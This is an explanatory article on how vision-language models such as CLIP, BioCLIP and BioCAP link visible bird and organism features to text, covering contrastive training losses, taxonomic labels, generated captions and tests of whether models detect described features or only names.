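# Vision-language models that connect visible features to descriptions, and how far they can be reused

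## What does linking visible features to descriptions mean, and what counts as reuse?

A vision-language model is a computer model that learns to relate images and text by training on both. People use these models to search photo collections by description, ask a chatbot about a picture, or identify a bird from a phone photo. Some of the training text describes visible properties, such as the shape of a bill or the colour of a wing bar. A property that helps tell one category from another is an identifying feature. Researchers want to know whether the models learn identifying features or only associate pictures with names, and whether what a model has learned in one setting works in another. Natural history suits these questions because field guides list the features that distinguish species, and a specialist can check the answer.

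### A sparrow and its description

*Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions* (Saha, Van Horn and Maji, 2024) pairs a photograph of a small brown bird with three texts: the word "birds", the name "vesper sparrow", and a sentence that mentions a small conical beak, a heavily streaked brown body, a long tail and a white eye-ring. Of these features, the eye-ring is especially useful for telling vesper sparrows from similar species. According to the Cornell Lab's *Vesper Sparrow Similar Species Comparison*, song sparrows also have streaks, usually more of them, but never have the white eye-ring. Savannah sparrows also lack the ring and have a yellowish stripe over the eye.

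A model that scores "vesper sparrow" above "song sparrow" for a photograph of a vesper sparrow has matched the picture to a name. It could do this using any regularity in the training pictures, including the open grassland where the species lives. Detecting a described feature is a separate ability. A model that has it will score the words "white eye-ring" higher for photographs that show a ring than for photographs that don't, whatever the species. A model can have both abilities without using the ring to reach the name. If it does use the ring, painting the ring out of the photograph should lower the score for "vesper sparrow".

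Saha and colleagues found that adding descriptions to species names barely helped CLIP, the best-known vision-language model of its type, identify birds. It named 50.5% of photographs correctly from species names alone and 50.7% with descriptions added. CLIP may have failed to detect the described features, or the names may already have provided whatever information the descriptions could add.

A species description may also include features that a particular photograph doesn't show. Vesper sparrows have white outer tail feathers, which show in flight, and a reddish shoulder patch that the Cornell Lab calls hard to see in the field. Neither may be visible on a perched bird. If a model scores "white outer tail feathers" highly for a bird with its tail folded, it is probably responding to the species rather than the feathers.

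### Encoders, embeddings and ways of using them

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings in the original CLIP models have from 512 to 1,024 numbers. A program can compare two embeddings by the angle between them, and a smaller angle means a closer match. Nobody assigns any of the numbers to a visible feature such as a bird's eye-ring, so only an experiment can show whether an embedding contains that information.

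A contrastive model scores how well an image and a text match. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training adjusts both so that an image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user supplies candidate texts and takes the one with the highest score. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, found that putting "A photo of a" in front of the label raised accuracy by 1.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Bare labels can be ambiguous, as with "crane", which in ImageNet names both a machine and a bird. The answer can only come from the user's list, because CLIP's probabilities always add up to one across the candidates. If a photograph shows a lark sparrow and that species isn't listed, another candidate will still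 get the highest score.

A generative vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Many open models join an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model through a small module that converts image embeddings into a form the language model can process alongside words. The user needs no candidate list and can ask why the bird is a vesper sparrow. But the answer may not match the image. When Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4 Vision, then a new OpenAI model, to describe a vesper sparrow, its caption included "keen eyes" and a "pointed beak" but no eye-ring. It also included a clear blue sky that was not in the photograph.

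Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task without training it on labelled examples of that task. Giving CLIP a list of species names is zero-shot use. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on data from the new task or place. It can take little compute. For example, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a set of bird photographs in under five minutes on one graphics processor.

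In a frozen-feature test, researchers leave the model unchanged and train only a simple classifier on its embeddings. A good result shows that the embeddings already held the information in an accessible form, but not that the right words will retrieve it. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot classification, which matches images to class names, with trained classifiers on the same CLIP embeddings. On most datasets, zero-shot accuracy was 10% to 25% below that of a classifier trained on the full set of labelled examples. On a collection of 102 kinds of flower, a classifier trained on just one labelled photograph of each kind also did better than zero-shot classification. CLIP's image embeddings evidently separated the flowers better than matching them to names did, so a zero-shot failure can come from the link to words rather than from the visual features.

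### From attribute lists to web captions

Recognition from a description predates CLIP. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, studied how to recognise categories that have no training images. They pointed out that this is the normal situation, since the world contains tens of thousands of object classes and people have collected and labelled images for very few. They described each category by its attributes, properties such as shape and colour that many categories share. To test this approach, they assembled 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, according to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009). They took the descriptions from an existing psychological table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal.

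The method has two stages. A set of classifiers first estimates, for a new photograph, how probable each attribute is. The program then looks for the category whose listed attributes fit those estimates best. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the rule as

$$f(x)=\arg\max_c \prod_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p(a_m^c\mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *c* a candidate category, *M* the number of attributes, and $a_m^c$ category *c*'s value for attribute *m* in the table. The numerator is the estimated probability of that value given the photograph. The denominator is the value's frequency among the training categories, so matching a rare value counts for more than matching a common one.

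With this design a person can see how much "white eye-ring" contributed to the answer, because the decision depends only on the attribute scores. An attribute classifier can still respond to the wrong thing, such as grass that tends to appear behind birds with eye-rings. The design's main weakness was accuracy, because errors in the attribute estimates carry through to the product. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) placed the approach in the "proof of concept" realm for that reason. Xian and colleagues add that the classifiers are trained to predict attributes but tested on predicting categories, and that labelling attributes by hand is expensive. By 2017, methods that learned one overall score between an image's embedding and a category's complete attribute list gave better results. CLIP's score has much the same form, with an embedded sentence in place of the list.

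The animal table describes whole categories. Telling sparrows apart takes finer detail, and checking whether a model has detected a feature takes labels for each photograph. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) provides both. The dataset, known as CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes (15 for belly colour alone) and for the positions of 15 body parts. The attribute vocabulary came from an online bird-identification tool, but workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the labels, so the term "expert attributes", which researchers sometimes use, is only half right. Wah and colleagues warned of annotation errors and subjective judgements. Their baseline program correctly named 10.3% of the birds from full photographs, and a similar one reached 17.3%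 when given the true positions of the body parts. CUB is still in use, and *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025) uses 150 of its species for training and 50 for testing.

CLIP learned from captions instead of an attribute table. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained on the text largely unedited. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using ImageNet's labels, matching a well-known earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. The captions needed no annotation and covered far more than any attribute table. But a web caption may name a bird without mentioning its eye-ring, since caption writers often have no reason to describe what anyone can see. Some later work adds descriptions of visible features. For *BioCAP* (2025), a language model selects passages about colours,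 shapes and markings from Wikipedia text on each species and drops those about behaviour and distribution. In one example, the text kept for the raccoon describes the black fur around its eyes.

The move to web text also loosened the meaning of "zero-shot". Originally, it meant that the model had not been trained on the test categories. Xian and colleagues apply this rule even to the network that supplies the image embeddings. The rule is easy to break, since Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some of the dataset's photographs also appear in ImageNet. Radford and colleagues call a test zero-shot if CLIP was not trained on that dataset, even if similar pictures were among its 400 million training images. They collected those images with 500,000 search queries that included the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, so photographs captioned "vesper sparrow" may well have been among them. A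 high zero-shot score for CLIP on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the model can recognise an unfamiliar bird from its description.

### Guided observation and automated monitoring

In guided observation, a model helps a person decide what to look at, what to look for or how to interpret what they see. For example, an app might suggest "vesper sparrow" and "song sparrow" to a birdwatcher and point out the eye-ring. She can look again, wait for the bird to fly and show its tail, and reject both suggestions. In automated monitoring, a model processes a continuing stream of images with little or no human review, so a wrong name can go into the record unchecked. In ecology, the images often come from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically.

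The two uses call for different measures of success. On ImageNet, CLIP's first answer was right 76.2% of the time, and the right answer was among its first five 95% of the time. The top-five figure is more relevant to a person choosing from a short list, provided she checks the options. For a system that stores only one name per photograph, the first-answer figure applies. Guided observation also depends more on the features themselves, since a birdwatcher who looks for the wrong mark may wrongly convince herself that she has identified the species.

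In monitoring, even a low error rate can produce more false sightings of a rare species than true ones. Suppose a network of cameras takes 50,000 photographs in a season, 20 of them of a rare species, and the model wrongly assigns that species to one in a thousand of the others. The record will contain about 50 false sightings and at most 20 true ones. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that common species do not dominate. This measure would not reveal the problem, because the score for the rare species depends only on the 20 photographs that show it.

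### Kinds of reuse

People say that a model "transfers" or "generalises" in several quite different situations.

| Reuse for | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New categories | The question and the subject | The species | Naming a sparrow absent from training |
| New tasks on the same subject | The animals | The question | Judging whether a bird is ill |
| New places and cameras | The question and often the species | Light, background, angle, equipment | Naming the same sparrow in a camera-trap image |
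| New fields | The training method, perhaps the encoder | The subject, its features and the words for them | Finding a tumour in a tissue image |

If a model has learned what "conical beak" and "eye-ring" look like on other birds, an unfamiliar sparrow may be just a new combination of familiar features. This helps little with a new task, which may need information that species names leave out. Healthy and sick vesper sparrows share a name, so training on names rewards a model for giving them similar embeddings. Models trained on general web data can also do poorly on such tasks. Saha and colleagues measured CLIP by average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking the right photographs first. CLIP scored 95.8 at picking out birds on road signs and 61.1 at picking out diseased zebra finches.

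A model that handles both new species and new tasks can still fail when the place or camera changes. This happens because of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. People tend to post their sharpest bird photographs, whereas a camera trap photographs whatever passes, even at night or half out of the frame. A model may have correctly linked a ring to a name but fail because the ring isn't visible, and better images would fix that. They wouldn't help a model that had relied on grassland instead of the ring, and nobody would notice that error until the camera was moved somewhere else.

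Features used to describe birds, such as eye-rings, are not useful for describing tissue samples. The training method has transferred easily between fields. CLIP is a simplified version of ConVIRT, which other researchers had developed for medical images. A trained model transfers less reliably. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a classifier trained on labelled examples using an older network's embeddings. CLIP outperformed the classifier by more than 20% on cars and food, but was weak on satellite images and lymph node tumours. They consider the satellite result a real shortcoming because people without special training can sort such images. They are less sure about the tumours, because almost no human could find one without first seeing examples, so a test that allows a few labelled examples may be fairer.

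## How does training on images and text teach a model identifying features?

CLIP is trained only to match each photograph to its own caption, with no list of features to look for. Its embeddings come to encode a feature such as an eye-ring if that feature helps with the matching. Whether it helps depends on what the captions describe and which other captions the model has to rule out.

### Matching photographs to captions

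Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on image-text pairs in batches of 32,768. For each batch, the two encoders produce embeddings for all the photographs and captions. The program then compares each photograph with each caption by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch of this size requires about a billion comparisons, and only 32,768 of them are between a photograph and its own caption.

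Next, the program turns the similarities into probabilities. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between photograph *i* and caption *j*. The program divides it by a number called the temperature, $\tau$, takes the exponential, and divides the result by the total for all *N* captions in the batch:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The loss for photograph *i* is $-\log p_{ii}$, using the natural logarithm. It is zero if the model gives the photograph's own caption a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. CLIP also runs the calculation in the other direction, choosing among the photographs for each caption, and averages the two. The result is the symmetric cross-entropy loss:

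$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]$$

After each batch, the training procedure adjusts both encoders slightly to lower this number.

The temperature controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If a photograph scores 0.8 with one caption and 0.6 with another, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 55% and 45%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 88% and 12%. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07.

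Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, which is hard because people describe the same picture in many ways. That model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted which words a caption contained, in any order. Learning became another four times faster when they switched from predicting words to matching images with captions. To match an image with its caption, the model needs only enough detail to rule out the other captions in the batch, and further detail does little to lower the loss.

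### Why look-alikes matter

A small example shows how much depends on the other captions in the batch. Suppose there are three captions, the temperature is 0.1, and a photograph of a vesper sparrow scores 0.8 with its own caption, 0.6 with a song sparrow's and 0.2 with a delivery van's.

| Caption | Similarity | exp(similarity / 0.1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper sparrow | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.879 |
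| Song sparrow | 0.6 | 403 | 0.119 |
| Delivery van | 0.2 | 7 | 0.002 |

The loss for this photograph is −log 0.879, or 0.129. Removing the song sparrow from the batch raises the correct caption's probability to 0.9975 and lowers the loss to about 0.0025. The loss drops because the correct caption is easier to distinguish from the remaining ones, even though the model has learned nothing more about sparrows.

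Suppose the model begins to use the eye-ring, so that the photograph's similarity to its own caption rises to 0.85 and its similarity to the song sparrow's caption falls to 0.55. The loss then falls from 0.129 to 0.050 with the song sparrow in the batch, but only from 0.0025 to 0.0015 without it. The same improvement lowers the loss about 80 times as much when the look-alike is there. The model needs only coarse features, such as feathers, to tell a sparrow from a van, and once it has those it gains almost nothing by learning the eye-ring.

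Real batches have thousands of captions, and the temperature determines how much a single look-alike counts among them. At a temperature of 0.1, one caption with a similarity of 0.6 adds as much to the denominator as 55 captions with a similarity of 0.2. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, it adds as much as about 300. A lower temperature therefore concentrates training on the closest look-alikes, if the batch contains any.

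Training on images and text may often fail to teach a model identifying features. Samuel Stevens, first author on BioCLIP, a biological version of CLIP, suspects in *Hierarchy in Vision Models* that the wrong captions in a random batch are usually so different from the right one that a model can pick the right one without learning fine detail. He suggests choosing the wrong captions deliberately. Early batches could mix organisms from the same kingdom but different phyla, and late batches could mix species from a single genus. This is only a proposal, but it follows from the arithmetic above.

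The model may not learn the eye-ring even when the batch includes a look-alike, because anything that separates the two sets of photographs will lower the loss. If the song sparrows perch in shrubs and the vesper sparrows stand in grassland, the background may separate them as well as the eye-ring does, and it fills much more of the picture.

Some newer models use a different loss. SigLIP, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, judges each image-text pair separately instead of making the captions compete:

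$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}\right)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, *t* plays the same role as $1/\tau$, and *b* is a learned offset that accounts for mismatches being far more common. With *t* = 10 and *b* = −7, the vesper sparrow photograph has a loss of 0.313 with its own caption, 0.313 with the song sparrow's and 0.007 with the van's. Unlike in CLIP, removing the song sparrow doesn't change the loss on the true pair. But it removes the only large penalty for confusing the two sparrows, so SigLIP also needs look-alikes to learn what distinguishes them.

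### Connecting an image encoder to a language model

Giordano Cicchetti's explainer *CLIP FUNDAMENTALS* cites LLaVA and BLIP-2 as generative models that use CLIP's image encoder. Many such encoders divide a photograph into square patches and compute an embedding for each. One common version of CLIP divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. To match images with text, CLIP condenses the patch embeddings into one. A generative model usually keeps the separate patch embeddings because they preserve more information about where things are in the image.

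The module that connects the encoder to the language model can be simple. In the first version of LLaVA, it was a single matrix multiplication that resized each patch embedding to match the language model's word embeddings. BLIP-2 uses a small network that summarises the whole image in 32 vectors. The language model then generates its answer one word at a time.

Developers train the combined model on images with questions and answers, or with captions. The loss adds up the model's surprise at each word of the correct answer:

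$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\log p(w_t\mid \text{image},\ \text{question},\ w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The model predicts each word from the image, the question and the words already written, so it can lower its loss without using the picture. A language model trained on bird guides can guess that "eye-ring" is likely to follow "a vesper sparrow with a white". It may then write the same phrase about a photograph in which the bird faces away. Invented details like the "keen eyes" in GPT-4 Vision's caption may have a similar origin, since that phrase would suit almost any bird.

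The image encoder also limits which features the model can learn to identify. If developers leave it unchanged while they train the rest, the language model can use only the visual information in the patch embeddings. In an image 224 pixels wide, a small bird's eye-ring may be one or two pixels across. If the encoder has lost that detail, training the language model can't recover it.

### Training on species names

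Both kinds of training depend on the text, and for most photographs of organisms the only reliable text is a name. *BioCLIP* (2023) describes a model trained on names alone. The model starts from OpenAI's trained CLIP and is trained further with the same loss on TreeOfLife-10M, which has more than 10 million images and over 450,000 different taxonomic names.

The names come in several forms. *BioVITA* (2026), which uses the same scheme for a model that also handles sound, lists five: the common name, the scientific name, the taxonomic sequence, and either of the last two combined with the common name. The program picks one at random each time. In BioCLIP, the taxonomic sequence runs from kingdom to species, so a vesper sparrow's label is "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Passerellidae Pooecetes gramineus". The song sparrow's label differs only in the last two words, which are "Melospiza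 melodia".

BioCLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so its representation of each word depends on the words before it. Taxonomic labels that begin alike will tend to get similar embeddings. To match them, the image encoder has to place two sparrow species close together but still distinct, and both far from a mushroom. That should favour features that a whole family shares, such as a conical beak, as well as those that separate its members. But the taxonomic hierarchy records ancestry, and related species don't always look alike.

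Training only on organisms makes the comparisons harder than they are in web data, because every wrong caption describes another living thing. Even so, an image is seldom compared with the caption of a close look-alike. BioCLIP's batches hold about 32,000 image-caption pairs. If images were spread evenly over the 450,000 names, a batch containing a vesper sparrow would have roughly a 7% chance of also containing a song sparrow. The actual chance is probably higher for familiar North American birds, which have many more photographs than the average species, and lower for two obscure beetles.

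In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested how much the form of the label matters. They trained a larger encoder on TreeOfLife-10M with each of three kinds of label: the full hierarchy, scientific names only, and one-hot labels. A one-hot label contains no text and only marks a species' position in a list, so the label for a vesper sparrow is as different from the label for a song sparrow as from the label for a mushroom. For the one-hot version, they also replaced the contrastive loss with a classifier's cross-entropy loss.

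Dropping the hierarchy but keeping scientific names lowered the score by 1.3 percentage points on FishNet, which tests whether a model's embeddings can be used to predict where fish live and similar facts. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *BioCLIP 2*, a fish counts as correct only if all nine of its labels are right. The loss is modest, and Gu and colleagues found that training on scientific names still separated species, as well as variants within a species, such as young and adult birds. However, the comparison may understate what the hierarchy contributes, because the first word of a scientific name is the genus, which is already one level of the hierarchy.

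One-hot labels gave worse results on every benchmark. This doesn't show that the text itself made the difference, since the labels and the loss changed together. Gu and colleagues also point out that a classifier with 952,000 outputs, one for each taxon in their full dataset, is hard to optimise. An earlier comparison in *BioCLIP* helps a little, as contrastive training generalised significantly better than hierarchical classification, which uses the taxonomy without a text encoder. According to the supplement to the 2024 conference version, the hierarchical method had a separate classifier for each of the seven ranks and added up their losses. So a model trained on the whole hierarchy can still do worse than one that learns from the names as text.

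The contrastive loss can penalize correct taxonomic labels, because it treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for a given photograph. Suppose a batch contains two photographs of vesper sparrows, both labelled "vesper sparrow". The two labels have identical embeddings, so the model cannot assign either photograph's own label a probability above one half, and the loss for each photograph is at least 0.693, however good the model is. If one label is the common name and the other is the scientific name, "Pooecetes gramineus", the model can lower its loss by treating a correct name as a mismatch.

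Tao, Sastry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Flat Labels*, found that conflicts of this kind noticeably harm performance when labels come from several taxonomic ranks. Lions and wolves are different species but both belong to the order Carnivora, so a wolf's label is wrong for a lion at the species rank but right at the order rank. The researchers tested BioCLIP on each rank separately using iNat21, a large set of wildlife photographs. BioCLIP chose the right species for 50.8% of the photographs but the right order for only 27.0%, even though an animal's species determines its order.

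To fix this, Tao and colleagues compare species labels only with species labels, families only with families, and so on up the hierarchy. They also count every photograph with the same label as a correct match, and give each rank equal weight. Fine-tuning BioCLIP this way raised accuracy to 78.2% at the order level and 63.0% at the species level, and raised the average over all seven ranks from 48.5% to 79.0%. Another method that fine-tunes BioCLIP on the same data reached an average of 63.0%, so the extra training can't account for the whole gain. Some of the gain probably comes from training the model on the same kind of shortened labels that it is tested with.

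Better handling of ranks doesn't teach a model the words for visible features. The label "Passerellidae" refers to a family whose members often have conical beaks, but it doesn't contain the word "beak". BioCLIP can learn to detect the beak because it helps with naming, without learning to connect it with the word. Training on names seems to have weakened some connections that CLIP already had. *BioCAP* compares the two models at the same encoder size. BioCLIP roughly doubled CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy at naming organisms, from 19.4% to 37.6%. But when matching bird photographs from the Cornell Lab to their text, BioCLIP had the right text among its first ten choices 15.4% of the time, compared with 33.8% for CLIP. On a similar test with plants, though, BioCLIP did better than CLIP, at 48.4% against 26.0%.

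### Adding descriptions of what is visible

BioCAP is BioCLIP's recipe with captions added. It appeared in October 2025, and each of its training images has both a taxonomic label and a generated sentence about the organism's appearance. The argument for adding captions is that a photograph and a good caption are two noisy views of the same traits. *BioCAP* writes this in simplified form as

$$x=Az^*+G\epsilon+\eta_x,\qquad c=Bz^*+D\epsilon+\eta_c$$

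where *x* is the image's embedding and *c* the caption's. The traits of the species, $z^*$, would include the eye-ring and the streaks. The circumstances of the photograph, such as pose and lighting, are $\epsilon$. The matrices *A*, *B*, *G* and *D* determine how strongly traits and circumstances affect each embedding, and the two $\eta$ terms are random noise.

Contrastive training strengthens whatever the image and the caption have in common. In this model, that is their cross-covariance:

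$$\Sigma_{xc}=AB^{\top}+GD^{\top}$$

The term $AB^{\top}$ comes from shared traits and $GD^{\top}$ from shared circumstances. If captions never mention the circumstances, $D$ is zero and only $AB^{\top}$ remains. A caption that describes only a bird's streaks and eye-ring would push the image encoder towards those traits, while one that also mentions the fence post under the bird would push it partly towards fence posts.

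This reasoning assumes that traits and circumstances are independent. That assumption is plausible for pose and lighting, but it fails for habitat. Vesper sparrows live in open country, so the eye-ring and the grass occur together in their photographs. If *C* is the covariance between traits and circumstances, a term $GC^{\top}B^{\top}$ remains even when *D* is zero. A model could therefore still learn to use grass as a cue, even if the captions never mention it.

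The equations also don't show why a caption should help more than a name, since a name contains nothing about pose or lighting either. Captions probably help more because they reuse words. "Vesper sparrow" applies to one species, while "white eye-ring" can appear in captions for many. Each time the phrase appears, the loss compares birds that have the ring with birds that don't, in different settings. Grass is then a less reliable shortcut, because some of the other species with the eye-ring live in forests.

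Accurate captions for 10 million images are hard to get. Paying experts to write them is not feasible, and a general vision-language model makes mistakes about fine detail. When one such model was asked simply to describe a photograph of a common elbow orchid, whose flowers resemble insects, it wrote a caption about a "tiny bug-like shape" on a stick. When it was prompted to concentrate on traits, its caption still included a small insect clinging to a stem.

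The BioCAP team reduced these errors by giving the captioning model Wikipedia text on the species' appearance and example captions for its taxonomic class, such as birds or insects. To find the Wikipedia text, they searched by scientific name and checked that the page's full classification matched. Where a species had no usable description, they tried its genus. This produced 132,000 descriptions, enough for 29.5% of the names in TreeOfLife-10M. The example captions show which traits are worth mentioning. An AI research tool proposed up to six per class, and two people with training in biology and computer science checked them against photographs and kept at most three, which left 896 examples for 347 classes.

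The captioning model, an open model called InternVL3 with 38 billion parameters, then wrote a sentence for each training image. With both kinds of help, it correctly described the orchid as having insect-like flowers on a slender, arching stem. Human evaluators chose the best of three captions for each of 200 images. When judging whether the description was visible in the photograph, they preferred the full method 82.4% of the time. This comparison doesn't measure how many captions contain an error. Captions can also include background details. The full method's caption for a red hot poker, a garden plant with orange and yellow flowers, mentions the pond and water lilies behind it.

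A taxonomic label such as "Pooecetes gramineus" and a caption about a streaked brown bird have different text embeddings, and a single image embedding can't be close to both. BioCAP therefore adds two projectors, small modules that each convert the image encoder's output into a separate embedding. Training matches one embedding to the label and the other to the caption. Both projectors share the image encoder, so what it learns from captions is available when the model names species. Versions with two projectors consistently outperformed a version with one.

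BioCAP averaged 46.4% zero-shot accuracy over ten species-naming tasks, compared with 37.6% for BioCLIP, which has an image encoder of the same size. The gain varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 64.4% on fungi and from 58.8% to 67.6% on North American birds, but only from 6.1% to 7.2% on plankton.

The improvement in matching images to descriptions was much larger. BioCAP averaged 53.5 over eight retrieval scores, and BioCLIP averaged 31.6. Four of the eight scores come from INQUIRE, a benchmark for searching natural-history photographs. On the Cornell Lab's birds, BioCAP ranked the right text in its top ten 56.5% of the time, and BioCLIP did so 15.4% of the time. BioCAP also beat the original CLIP there by more than 20 points, so training on captions more than made up for the matching accuracy lost by training on names.

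### When captions are wrong or generic

Generating captions takes a lot of computing, so the gain might have come from spending more computing on the same images. To check, the BioCAP team trained a names-only model for twice as long, but it remained well behind the versions with captions. They then tried different kinds of caption on TreeOfLife-1M, a smaller dataset, keeping the rest of the training the same.

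| Text added to species names | Naming species | Finding the text for an image | Finding the image for a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 30.5 | 31.2 |
| A sentence from the species' Wikipedia description | 30.0 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Generated caption, "describe this image in short" | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.2 |
| Generated caption, told to focus on traits | 30.8 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| The same, with model captions | 31.8 | 47.5 | 48.1 |
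| The same, with model captions and Wikipedia text | 33.8 | 54.7 | 54.3 |

The captions from the short prompt made the model worse than no captions, by 3.2 points on naming species and by 3 to 4 points on retrieval. *BioCAP* attributes this to inaccurate descriptions, which fits its account of noise. If a caption calls an orchid an insect, training moves the model's representation of the photograph closer to those of real insects. But the short-prompt captions are also vaguer than the other generated captions, and in the examples that *BioCAP* prints, they omit the species name, which the others include. One describes a white-eared honeyeater as a small bird with green feathers and a white patch. That is accurate but fits many other birds, so it gives the model little to distinguish them by. The experiment didn't vary the error rate alone, so it can't show how many wrong captions a model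 can tolerate.

Generic text had a different effect. Adding sentences from Wikipedia raised retrieval by about 16 points but did not change species naming. Such sentences are normally true of the species, but they are the same for every photograph. They seem to work like a longer name, teaching the model which words go with which species. That is often enough to find the right description, but it does not teach the model which part of the picture the words refer to. For a vesper sparrow, a sentence about white outer tail feathers would be attached to photographs of both perched and flying birds.

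Generic text therefore produced about two thirds of the retrieval gain that the best captions did. A high retrieval score alone doesn't show that a model has linked words to visible features, since learning what is usually written about each species would also raise the score. Naming improved only with captions written for the individual photograph, and the best of these added 3.6 points. That gain is smaller than the retrieval gain, but it is better evidence that captions changed what the image encoder detects.

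The choice of captioning model affected naming accuracy less than the help the model was given. Replacing the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 with one twice the size raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, and a model of similar size from another developer gave 34.1%. An 8-billion-parameter version gave 31.7%. Three model captions per class worked about as well as five.

Captions for some species also helped the model identify others. The BioCAP team divided the species by whether Wikipedia had a usable description of them. With names as the only training text, the model correctly named 43.5% of test images of species without descriptions. Adding captions only for the species with descriptions raised this to 46.6%. Captioning the remaining species too, without help from Wikipedia, raised it to 48.8%. A model that had only memorised a description for each species would have gained nothing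 from captions about different ones. The 3.1-point rise from captions of other species is consistent with the encoder having become better at detecting features that many species share.

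## Do the models recognise the described features or only the names?

Two groups tested CLIP on the CUB bird photographs and drew opposite conclusions. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022) found that descriptions of visible features made CLIP more accurate and seemed to explain its choices. *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (Yun, Bhalla and colleagues, 2022) found little sign that CLIP recognised the attributes on CUB's list. Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the prompts.

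### Two tests of CLIP

Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which features help to distinguish each category in a photo. They joined each feature to the category's name, in the form "vesper sparrow, which has a white eye-ring". A category's score is the average over its descriptions:

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(d_i,x)$$

Here *x* is the photograph, $d_1$ to $d_m$ are the descriptions of category *c*, and $\phi(d_i,x)$ is CLIP's similarity between the photograph and one of them. The program picks the category with the highest average, and a user can see which descriptions scored well. In one example, CLIP classified an airliner as an albatross when given only the category names. With descriptions, it classified the image as an airliner, and several airliner features had high scores.

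Across four versions of CLIP, descriptions raised accuracy over category names alone by 3.2 to 4.5 points on ImageNet, but by only 0.4 to 1.8 points on CUB's birds. The ImageNet gain also depends on how the names are worded. With the smallest version, Menon and Vondrick measured 58.5% for names and 63.0% for descriptions. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, put CLIP's usual wording, "A photo of a", before each name and got 62.0% without descriptions. Descriptions improved on that baseline by 1.1 points.

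Yun and colleagues had CLIP score each photograph against prompts that described CUB's 312 attributes without naming any species, such as "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle". They then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from those scores, and it was right for 52.6% of the test photographs.

That accuracy doesn't show that CLIP recognised the attributes. Each attribute score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding, and the classifier takes a weighted sum of the scores. Together, the two steps are a linear classifier on the embedding, much like a frozen-feature test, so scores for 312 unrelated texts might have worked too.

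Yun and colleagues therefore added a second test. They kept the trained classifier but replaced CLIP's scores with the true attributes of each bird. If the classifier had learned which features belong to which species, correct information should have helped it, but accuracy fell to 8.0%. A classifier trained on the true attributes from the start reached 98.0%. Of the attributes that the classifier trained on CLIP's scores weighted most heavily for a species, 37.6% belonged to that species, compared with 96.5% for the classifier trained on true attributes.

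The swap replaces graded scores with ones and zeros, which could lower a classifier's accuracy even if CLIP's scores were good. This change of format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same swap improved results on a collection of photographs with two-part labels such as "ripe apple". The 98.0% is also less impressive than it looks, because the attributes almost identify the species by themselves. CUB's labels are inconsistent, so Yun and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same attributes. As a result, a bird counts as having a feature even when the photograph hides it.

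### The name in the prompt

Menon and Vondrick included category names because many features are relative. A "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. But if a prompt contains both the name and the feature, the name can produce the match by itself. As a simplification, suppose that the similarity is the sum of two parts:

$$\phi(d,x)\approx n_c(x)+f_d(x)$$

The first part, $n_c(x)$, measures how well the photograph fits the name, and the second, $f_d(x)$, measures how well it fits the feature. Suppose CLIP can't detect eye-rings, so $f_d(x)$ is the same for every photograph. A photograph of a vesper sparrow would still score highly with "vesper sparrow, which has a white eye-ring" because it fits the name. Anyone who saw the eye-ring near the top of the list of scores might conclude that CLIP had used it.

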